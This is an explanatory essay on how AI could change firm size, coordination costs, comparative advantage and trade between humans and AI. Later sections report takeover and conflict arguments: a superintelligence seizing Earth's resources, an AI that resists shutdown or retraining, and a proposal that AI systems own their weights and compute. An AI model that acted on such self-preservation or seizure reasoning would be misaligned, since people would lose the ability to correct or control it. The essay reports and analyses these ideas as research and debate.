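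Suppose any task costs 12 to buy on the market, and the nth task a firm does in-house costs 2 + 0.1n. The 80th task costs 10 in-house, so the firm does it itself. The 100th costs 12, and the firm buys every task beyond that. The firm stops growing because each additional in-house task costs more than the last. If every in-house task cost 10, this calculation would give no limit to the firm's size.

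Later economists, above all Oliver Williamson, worked out which transactions are risky to leave to the market. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) lists the features he thought mattered: how specialized the investment is, how uncertain the terms are and how often the deal recurs. For example, a supplier might spend 100 on a machine that makes parts for one customer and would be worth only 30 elsewhere. Once the machine is in place, the customer can push down the price of the parts until the supplier earns little more than 30 from the machine. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that foresees it won't buy the machine without a protective contract. If no contract can cover every eventuality, the customer may have to own the machine itself.

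### The best size of a team

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a reprint of their 1992 paper, used a similar trade-off to explain how finely people specialize. Adam Smith had thought that the size of the market sets the main limit, but they argued that the cost of coordinating specialists more often does. In their model, n identical workers divide a job equally. With more members, each has fewer tasks and gets better at them, so the benefit per member B(n) rises. The coordination cost per member C(n) rises too, because members shirk, hold each other up and misunderstand one another. Net output per member is

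y = B(n) − C(n),

which is highest where one more member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

For example, if B(n) = 10√n and C(n) = n, the best team has 25 members, each producing 50 − 25 = 25. If coordination losses were halved, so that C(n) = n/2, the best team would have 100 members, each producing 50. If there were no coordination losses, everyone in the market should join the same team.

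A team in this sense can span several firms. Becker and Murphy count companies that supply doors to General Motors as part of the team that makes its cars, though contracts rather than a manager coordinate their work. Easier coordination therefore favors larger teams of specialists, but those specialists could work for one owner or for hundreds.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason why one organization can't run everything. The facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people, and many are never written down, such as a shopkeeper's observation that regular customers are switching to a cheaper brand. Prices let others act on such facts without learning them. If a tin mine floods, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the flood.

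Hayek wrote that the dispersed knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) asked whether AI has changed this. According to his column, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*, even an all-powerful language model couldn't cope with dispersed information, by Hayek's reasoning.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, are less sure that such knowledge has to stay local. In their model, AI turns what local staff know from experience into records that headquarters can use, and lets headquarters process more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that this is possible.

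But a record contains only what someone has already noticed, and conditions keep changing. People may also hide what they know. A branch manager who expects headquarters to cut his budget has a reason to exaggerate how much he needs, and better data processing helps only partly if he also supplies the data.

### Dai's argument for one AGI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI, thinks AI could remove that motive. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, makes the argument in four steps:

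1. Many industries already have large economies of scale.
2. Conflicts of interest offset them. The cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies grow to a certain size and stop.
3. In a company whose workers are all AGIs that try to do what the chief executive wants, almost all of the costs that come from differing values would disappear.
4. Such companies could grow much larger. Judged only by efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

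Dai takes a broad view of scale in the first step, including fixed costs, network effects and the gain when monopolies in different industries merge. Suppose customers buy 12 − p units of a product at price p, and production costs nothing. A single monopolist charges 6, sells 6 units and earns 36. If one monopolist makes a component and another turns it into the product, the first charges 6 for the component, the second charges 9 for the product, and they sell only 3 units. Together they earn 27. Merging would lower the price and raise their combined profit, but so would a contract in which the component maker charges a fixed fee of 22 and nothing per unit. The component maker would then earn 22 instead of 18, and its partner 14 instead of 9.

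The third step also covers costs that arise when people have reasons to hide information. Suppose a product costs 1 to make, and one buyer values it at 10 and another at 4. A seller who can't tell them apart earns more by charging 10 and selling one than by charging 4 and selling two, so the second buyer goes without, although he values the product at more than it costs to make. If the second buyer said what it was worth to him, the seller could charge him a little less than 4 and both would gain, but then the first buyer would claim to value it at 4 too. Copies of one AGI with the same values could tell each other the truth.

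Dai thinks a company of AGI copies could grow larger than the groups of copied brain emulations that Shulman described. An owner who picked the best emulation for each job would end up with workers who have different values, whereas AGI copies could specialize and probably still share the same values.

### Costs that remain when everyone agrees

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling, provided developers can build human-level AGI that tries to do what its principal wants. But in the comments he questioned whether conflicts of interest are the main problem in large companies. When he worked at such companies, he was not at odds with them, but their plans were too large and complex for him to understand. He thought explaining the full plan to AGI workers could also take a lot of resources.

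Dai answered with an idea from Hanson. A merged company could let each division run like a separate firm, with a chief executive who steps in only in the rare cases when coordinating them is worthwhile. Divisions would charge each other efficient prices, and nobody would need to understand the whole plan. If this worked, a merged company would never do worse than separate ones.

Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest hinder coordination significantly more than other factors do. Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate poorly. Dai had asked Hanson what else gets in the way and received no answer.

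For example, Becker and Murphy note that most pediatricians don't specialize in particular childhood diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Parents would face this problem even if the doctors cared only about the child's health. The overhead that researchers measured in teams of AI agents working for one user also doesn't depend on conflicting interests.

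The strength of Dai's argument depends on how much of the coordination cost comes from conflict. Suppose the benefit per member is still 10√n, coordination initially costs n per member, and AI removes only the part of that cost due to conflict.

| Share of coordination cost due to conflict | Best team size after AI removes it | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 156 | 62.5 |
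| 90% | 2,500 | 250 |
| all | everyone | limited only by the market |

Even if conflict accounts for 90% of the cost, removing it makes the best team size a hundred times larger but still finite. Dai's claim that almost all internal coordination costs would disappear is explicitly about costs caused by differences in values. It is a better argument for much larger companies than for a single company, unless Hanson's divisions keep the remaining costs from rising with size.

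### Whose goals the copies share

Dai assumes that the AGI workers are loyal to one person. *The Coasean Singularity*, a 2025 chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on AI agents in markets, divides the problem of loyalty into learning what a principal wants and acting on it. Principals can't spell out every case in advance, and agents can misread the instructions they do get. If all copies of an agent misread an instruction the same way, they will coordinate smoothly but do the wrong thing.

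Loyalty to the chief executive also doesn't resolve conflicts between the executive and the shareholders. Their interests may differ, and a workforce that follows every order makes it easier for the executive to act against the shareholders. Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI project with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees to become informants. This helps the executive, but shareholders sometimes learn about fraud from informants.

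The assumption also distinguishes one AGI from a set of specialized services like those Drexler proposed. Shah thought conflicts of interest would probably persist between services, each optimized for its own task. Dai agreed and saw this as a competitive pressure to move from separate services to one AGI.

### Losing competitors as a check on mistakes

Shah also pointed out that a merged company loses some information. When separate firms do the same job, some fail, which shows who was doing it badly, but divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai replied that divisions can keep separate accounts, so the company can close one that loses money, although it may be hard to judge how much that division benefits the rest of the company. Shah had pictured each division as the only producer in its field, so the company would have no alternative to it, however inefficient it was. But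 he wasn't sure of this, and guessed that the effect was small.

Merging an industry into one organization could be riskier if copies of one model make all the decisions. Suppose each decision maker has a 20% chance of choosing a bad production method. If five rivals choose independently, the chance that all of them choose badly is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and otherwise customers can buy from one that chose well. If one AGI decides for the whole industry, the chance is 20%, and replacing the managers of a failing division with other copies may not help. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so real rivals would provide less protection than this calculation suggests. A merged company could deliberately run different models in competing divisions, but it would have to make sure they all shared its goals.

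### Whether governments would allow it

Shah doubted that companies would be allowed to grow so large, since the law already prevents many mergers. Dai thought that countries limit the size of companies partly because oversized ones make their economies less efficient. If AGI reverses this, he argued, countries that allow concentration would pull ahead, and some might nationalize their industries and put them under one AGI. He later added that such laws also exist because people fear concentrated power, and that this fear would remain.

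Shah thought this fear was the main reason. He agreed that military competition would pressure countries to centralize, but he didn't see why economic competition would, since inefficient countries don't disappear. Dai answered that they would lose influence. He cited the many Western intellectuals who favored central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform the West's, and conceded that the example is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. The warning is fair, since an economy can have giant firms for reasons other than efficiency. According to Becker and Murphy, there is abundant evidence that firms in the planned economies of Eastern Europe were large and carried vertical integration to extremes.

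### Merging by combining goals

Copies of one AGI might share goals from the start. In a 2008 message to a mailing list, Dai had already considered AIs that begin with different goals. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of this but adds the problem of getting managers and workers to act in the company's interest.

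Dai (2008) suggested in *Trade or Merge* that AIs might avoid that cost. If two AIs each have a utility function, which scores every outcome, they could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their scores, and give it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Repeated mergers could turn a society of AIs into a singleton.

Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) showed that such a merger can fail. One AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same goal for staples. Suppose the merged AI would have a 99% chance of success with staples and 98% with paperclips. It would pursue only staples, because no mixture of the two scores as well. The paperclip AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Tossing a coin to choose the goal would give each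 AI a nearly even chance, but an agent that maximizes its expected score has no reason to toss a coin when one option is better.

Differences in belief can also prevent a merger, even if both AIs value the same thing. In Dai's example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 spent elsewhere. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate. Dai concluded that AIs might agree to merge only into one that breaks the standard rules of rational choice.

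The proposal also works only if the parties have goals they can inspect and average. In the LessWrong discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a skeptic found it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions, in which case merging goals might be no easier for them than for people. The skeptic also doubted that cooperating with a near-copy of oneself is trivial. Dai replied that there are ways to extend the argument.

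Even if the AIs could combine their goals, they would have to bargain over how much weight each goal gets. An AI that works for a company also doesn't own the assets it would hand over, so its principal would have to consent. Dai noted that minds that can't build a joint successor but can rewrite their own goals might need a trusted third party to check that everyone has done so, and that no third party remains when only two groups are left.

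### When markets get cheaper too

Dai's 2019 argument concerns costs inside the firm. AI agents may also reduce the cost of dealing with other firms, and Coase pointed out in a footnote that most inventions change both costs. The telephone, for example, makes it easier to manage a distant branch and to call a supplier. Firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more.

Take a task that costs 10 to organize inside a firm and 12 to buy on the market.

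| | Cost inside | Cost on the market | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 12 | the firm |
| AI lowers market costs more | 4 | 3 | an outside supplier |
| AI lowers internal costs more | 2 | 5 | the firm |

In the middle row, AI has cut the firm's internal cost by 60%, yet the work moves to the market. Even if Dai is right that internal costs would stop rising with size, the firm expands only if those costs are below market costs. A firm that could organize any number of tasks at a cost of 4 each would take on every task if the market cost were 5 and none if it were 3.

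Shahidi and colleagues give reasons to expect AI agents to make markets much cheaper to use. Transaction costs come largely from human work, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. AI agents could do all of this at little cost, so they could ask many suppliers for quotes at once or start negotiating over a summer rental a year and a half in advance.

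Agents might also reduce the problem of hidden information without sharing any goals. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave because the question could put the employer off. If all applicants' agents commit in advance to asking every legally permitted question, the employer learns nothing about an applicant from being asked.

However, cheap agents can flood employers with applications, making good candidates harder to find. Sellers may respond to agents that compare prices by making their prices harder to compare. A shopping platform's agent may steer customers toward the platform's own products. Shahidi and colleagues base their chapter mostly on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurement, and they treat the overall effect on welfare as an open question.

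Writers on AI and firms disagree about whether AI will do more to lower the cost of coordinating inside a firm or the cost of trading in a market. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons firms may grow. Agents keep improving with data, a firm can copy the improvements to all its agents, and lower coordination costs may let it enter new industries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their prediction of larger firms. But growth in firm size is weak evidence about coordination costs, because firms could also be growing for other reasons, such as the high fixed cost of technology.

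*The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the most efficient firm size will shrink unevenly if agents make markets cheaper to use. A company can't easily move its records out of a complicated software system, which is a new form of the specialized investment Williamson described. Work that depends on such a system may stay under one owner while other work moves to outside suppliers.

*Going Headless* (2026) applies the reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting separate parts was expensive. If an agent can connect the parts cheaply, customers are less willing to pay for the bundle, except for the parts that are still hard to assemble.

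Responsibility may be one of those parts. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that someone has to stand behind an AI system's output, and that it becomes less clear who when several companies' systems contribute. If an accounting firm's agent hires five outside agents to prepare an audit, the client will still want one firm to answer for it, though that firm need not own the five agents.

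## Comparative advantage between strong and weak AI systems

An accounting firm's agent has a reason to hire outside agents if they can do part of the audit for less than it would cost to do that part itself. This can be true even if the firm's agent is better at every task. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo explained why countries trade under the same conditions. A country that is worse at producing everything can sell the goods it is least bad at, which frees its partner's time for what the partner does best. Ecologists have used this principle, called comparative advantage, to explain why plants and fungi specialize.

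### Ricardo's argument with chips

Suppose that in one hour on one chip, system A can write 10 pieces of code or 10 proofs, and system B can write 4 pieces of code or 1 proof. The two systems have different owners, and each owner has 10 chip-hours to use. A gives up one proof for each piece of code it writes, while B gives up only a quarter of a proof. B therefore has the comparative advantage in code, even though A writes code 2.5 times as fast.

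| How the owners use the 20 chip-hours | Code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Each system splits its time evenly | 70 | 55 |
| B writes only code, and A spends 3 hours on code and 7 on proofs | 70 | 70 |
| A's model runs on all the chips | 70 | 130 |

In the second row, the owners together get 15 more proofs and lose no code. Both are better off at any exchange rate between a quarter of a proof and one proof per piece of code. At half a proof, B's owner trades 20 pieces of code for 10 proofs and ends up with 20 pieces of code and 10 proofs, instead of 20 and 5. A's owner ends up with 50 pieces of code and 60 proofs, instead of 50 of each. At a rate of 0.3, A's owner would get 14 of the 15 extra proofs. Comparative advantage shows that there is a gain but doesn't determine how the owners split it.

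### Running the stronger model on every chip

The third row shows what happens when B's chips run A's weights. Output rises by another 60 proofs, four times the gain from specializing. The owners still trade, but instead of selling code, B's owner could license A's model and use it to make 20 pieces of code and 80 proofs. Any license fee between 10 and 70 proofs leaves both owners better off than they were when B's owner sold code. B's owner could also rent its chips to A's owner for a similar gain, much as xAI rents a data center to Anthropic.

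Ricardo's argument assumes that neither producer can use the other's scarce input. A country can't lend its workers to a partner and have them be as productive as the partner's own workers, but a chip that has been running system B can run system A a few minutes later, which leaves B with nothing to do.

B stays in use only if something prevents this swap:

- **Weights that B's owner can't copy.** A's owner may keep the weights secret and refuse to license the model, or charge more than 70 proofs for it.
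- **Private data.** B's owner may have trained it on records that A's developer can't get, such as a hospital's. B might then be better than A at some tasks, so it would have an absolute advantage there.
- **Hardware that suits B.** A may be too large for the memory of B's chips. If A could write only 3 pieces of code per hour on them, B's 4 would be better, although A writes 10 on its own chips.
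- **Restricted access.** A developer may offer its strongest model only to selected customers, or a government may prohibit its export.

These barriers can weaken over time. Rivals can train on a model's outputs, and the next generation of chips may have more memory.

Even without the barriers, a small model that handles routine requests more cheaply than a large one would stay in use, because it is the stronger system for that work.

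Trade between a strong and a weak party lasts if there is a gain from trading, if the terms cover what each party needs to sustain itself, and if taking the other's resources costs more than trading for them. Ricardo's argument establishes only that the gain exists. Most of the dispute about trade with advanced AI is over whether the other two conditions would hold with people as the weaker party.

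### Smith on why people might keep their jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith applied Ricardo's argument to people and AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI one day becomes better than people at everything, mainly because compute limits AI but not people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly notes that time limits people while compute limits AI. An hour of a person's time can't run an AI model, so the copying problem doesn't arise in the same way.

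In Smith's example, the same compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. The human still sees the patient, because using the compute for the appointment would give up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine.

Some readers objected that compute will become very cheap. Smith answered that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so using it for a minor task always means giving up something better. But the human doctor's job depends on the price of the compute for an AI appointment. At $2,000, no patient would pay for the AI appointment, and the human doctor can charge up to $200. At $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human can charge at most $100. Below $800, the human couldn't compete even by working for free. The doctor could look for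 another task, but Smith's argument doesn't establish what that task would pay.

Smith doesn't claim that good jobs are guaranteed. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after cars arrived, because the land and human effort needed to keep them had more profitable uses. People and AI both need energy, and if energy were the only limit on compute, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent that. He also doubts that energy alone will limit compute, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he emphasized that the argument needs some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, and suggested laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy.

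### When the gains don't pay for upkeep

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the disagreement about compute prices as a clash between two principles that economists have found to hold. The first is that when the number of workers grows, people find new productive things for them to do, so labor keeps its value. If this holds for AGI, its services will stay expensive and less capable people can still find work. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and the product becomes cheaper. If this holds for AGI, which developers can manufacture by making more chips, people will have to compete with a very cheap substitute. Byrnes thinks that if both principles hold, the economy will grow by far more than 100% a year, which contradicts a third well-tested belief, that economies don't grow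 that fast.

Byrnes guesses that the chips and electricity for a superhuman AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour. If so, no employer would pay a person more than that for work an AGI could do equally well, and the person would earn less than 80 cents in an eight-hour day. They would still have a comparative advantage in something, but couldn't afford food on those wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also argues that comparative advantage doesn't keep wages above any particular level.

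In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), Byrnes blames some of the confusion about future AI on the words "labor" and "capital". Factories can produce AGI, as they do capital, but AGI can also found companies and learn new skills, as workers do. In a reply to a reader of an earlier post, he compared a person in this economy to a moody seven-year-old applying to work for a superintelligent chief executive, who could "hire" another copy of itself for less.

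The same reasoning explains why system B stopped working in the chip example. B needs a chip to run, and A could make 10 pieces of code or proofs an hour on that chip, so A's owner would pay up to 10 an hour to rent it. B makes at most 4 an hour with it, which doesn't cover the rent. People are better off than B as long as their food and land are hard to turn into compute. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough.

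The case against human work assumes that AI is a close substitute for people. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader argues that if cheaper AIs are perfect substitutes, it would make more sense to spend the resources that keep people alive on more AI labor. Another replies that this is "a very big if". People still watch human chess players, although computers beat all of them. Byrnes accepts that some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. But if people earn money only from one another and spend some of it on AI products, their combined wealth shrinks. They would need another source of income, such as capital or a state basic income.

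### When taking pays more than trading

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a stronger party may value a weaker party's resources more than trade with it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he works through a version of Ricardo's argument in which trade saves one country 1 hour of work out of 26 and the other 5 out of 50. He accepts the arithmetic but says it assumes that both countries go on existing. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth at least as much to the settlers as the trade.

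Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might not leave Earth its sunlight, even if doing so meant losing very little energy. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence enclosing the Sun to capture its energy would lose only that much by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Someone could sell him a cookie for $77 only if he couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere. On this view, a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight only if it cared about something on Earth, or if people could use that sunlight to produce more of what it wants than it could itself.

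In the chip example, the temptation grows with the gap in ability. Suppose A becomes 100 times as productive while B stays the same and the price of code remains half a proof.

| | A makes 10 per chip-hour | A makes 1,000 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A's output from its own chips | 100 | 10,000 |
| What A's owner gains by buying 20 pieces of code from B | 10 | 10 |
| What A's owner gains by taking B's chips | 100 | 10,000 |

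The gain from trading falls from 10% of A's output to 0.1%, while taking the chips always doubles A's output. If A's owner can rent the chips, it has less reason to take them, because it already gets part of their value. If it pays 60 of the original 100 units in rent, taking the chips would save only those 60 units, so taking them is worthwhile only if it costs less than 60. In general, a weaker party can safely charge a stronger one no more in rent than it would cost the stronger one to take the rented asset.

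*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) turns a similar comparison into a bargaining model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI gives them that fifth, and this is enough to sustain the human labor it relies on, it gets 80% of the output it would have with all the resources and that labor. If it takes everything and loses the labor, it gets a fraction θ of that full output. A trade can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ is below 80%. The AI's ability cancels out of this comparison, so people's protection depends on how much the AI needs their labor.

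Once the AI no longer needs people, θ is 100%, and people can keep their fifth only if they can destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. This becomes harder as AI improves. Destroying 50 units of output would be a serious loss to an AI that makes 100, but not to one that makes 10,000.

Mohseni also shows that a bargain can be peaceful and voluntary but still bad for one side. People who would lose half of what they had before AI if negotiations failed would accept a deal that left them with 60% of it. They would be better off than with no agreement, but worse off than in a world without AI.

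Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AI will stop depending on people as it improves, and acknowledges that the dependence could continue if new tasks for people keep appearing. In the model, an AI that cares about people can also share with them even if they have nothing to offer.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Law can discourage taking from others. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law instead encourages it when AI systems have goals that differ from ours. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. In their game-theoretic model, each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither did.

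"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a new cancer drug. Each deal leaves both sides a little better off, and a party that expects billions of such deals has a lot to lose by attacking. A right not to be shut down wouldn't have this effect, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

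Whether trade keeps the peace depends heavily on how long each side expects to need the other. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5. A party that expects to trade for ten years gains more from peace, but one that expects to need nothing from the other after three years gains more from attacking. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep a comparative advantage for much longer than many expect, but they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. The weaker side may also attack first, because it can't rely on the stronger side to keep today's terms. Mohseni draws on research on the causes of war, which finds that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep those terms once it is stronger.

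*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems own their weights and the compute they need to exist. It argues that they would want this partly to protect themselves from each other. Ownership would help a weak system more than the right to sell its work would. If system B owned its 10 chip-hours, it could rent nine of them to A and run itself on the tenth, however badly it wrote code. Hanson has argued that people could live on what they own in the same way, provided that all parties accept the law. But it is unclear who the owner would be when a system can be copied, and *Against Coercion* leaves that question to public debate.

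### Would AI projects share, or would one pull ahead?

Whether the weaker parties stay worth trading with depends partly on how wide the gap between AI systems becomes. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the likely size of this gap on the Overcoming Bias blog in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, so one project could go from unimportant to dominant before others could react. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many groups, as it had in farming and industry, and he thought projects that traded and shared their parts would beat those that worked in isolation. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

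Much of the disagreement is about how much improvements speed up further improvement. Suppose two projects start with abilities of 100 and 90, and the leader improves by 50 in the first year. If doubling a project's ability quadruples its yearly improvement, the leader's advantage grows from 11% to 35% in three years. If quadrupling a project's ability only doubles its yearly improvement, the advantage shrinks to 7% over the same period. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asked each side to state formally how it thinks ability affects the rate of improvement, so that its view could be tested against historical evidence.

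The record up to 2026 fits Hanson's view better, since rivals have reproduced new methods within months and the lead has changed often. But people did most of the research then, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns AI that improves itself, so this close competition is only weak evidence against it.

Sharing weights would affect AI systems and their owners differently. If A's owner shares A's weights, B becomes obsolete, but B's owner can make as much per chip as A's owner. If A's owner keeps the weights private and pulls far ahead, B stays in use because its owner has nothing better to run. That owner could still trade, but from a much weaker position.

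### Markets among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business with each other. The permeability of a sandbox economy is the extent to which it and the human economy affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox would be safe but of no use to anyone outside it. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people often couldn't step in to stop a bad chain of trades, so the paper calls for safeguards to be in place in advance.

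A permeable market can drain money from weaker traders. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models a trading game with two people and an AI that spends everything it earns on its own services. Suppose the AI's service is worth 100 to a buyer and a person's is worth 80. Someone with one coin can buy from the AI once and get 100, but the coin never comes back. If the two people buy from each other instead, the coin returns every second round, and the first buyer has received 160 after three rounds. In one equilibrium of the game, people don't buy from the AI, even though each purchase from it would be worth more. This result depends on the AI buying nothing from people. An AI that had to pay them for chips and electricity would return some of the money.

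*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents will help with some disputes, because they can consider more possible deals and monitor whether both sides keep to an agreement. But if companies adopt agents to gain an advantage over competitors, conflicts could become faster and larger. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) suggests that "hyper-switching", where agents constantly compare options and move to a better one, could destabilize markets that would otherwise settle into cooperation.

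Hyper-switching would weaken the main protection that Salib and Goldstein rely on, which is the value of future deals. Suppose a supplier earns 1 from each honest sale and could gain 5 by cheating once. It earns more by being honest if its customer would otherwise stay for ten sales, but more by cheating if the customer's agent is likely to leave after two sales anyway, unless other buyers find out or a court can make the supplier pay. So markets among agents that switch partners quickly would need reliable records of who has cheated, even if every trade benefits both sides.
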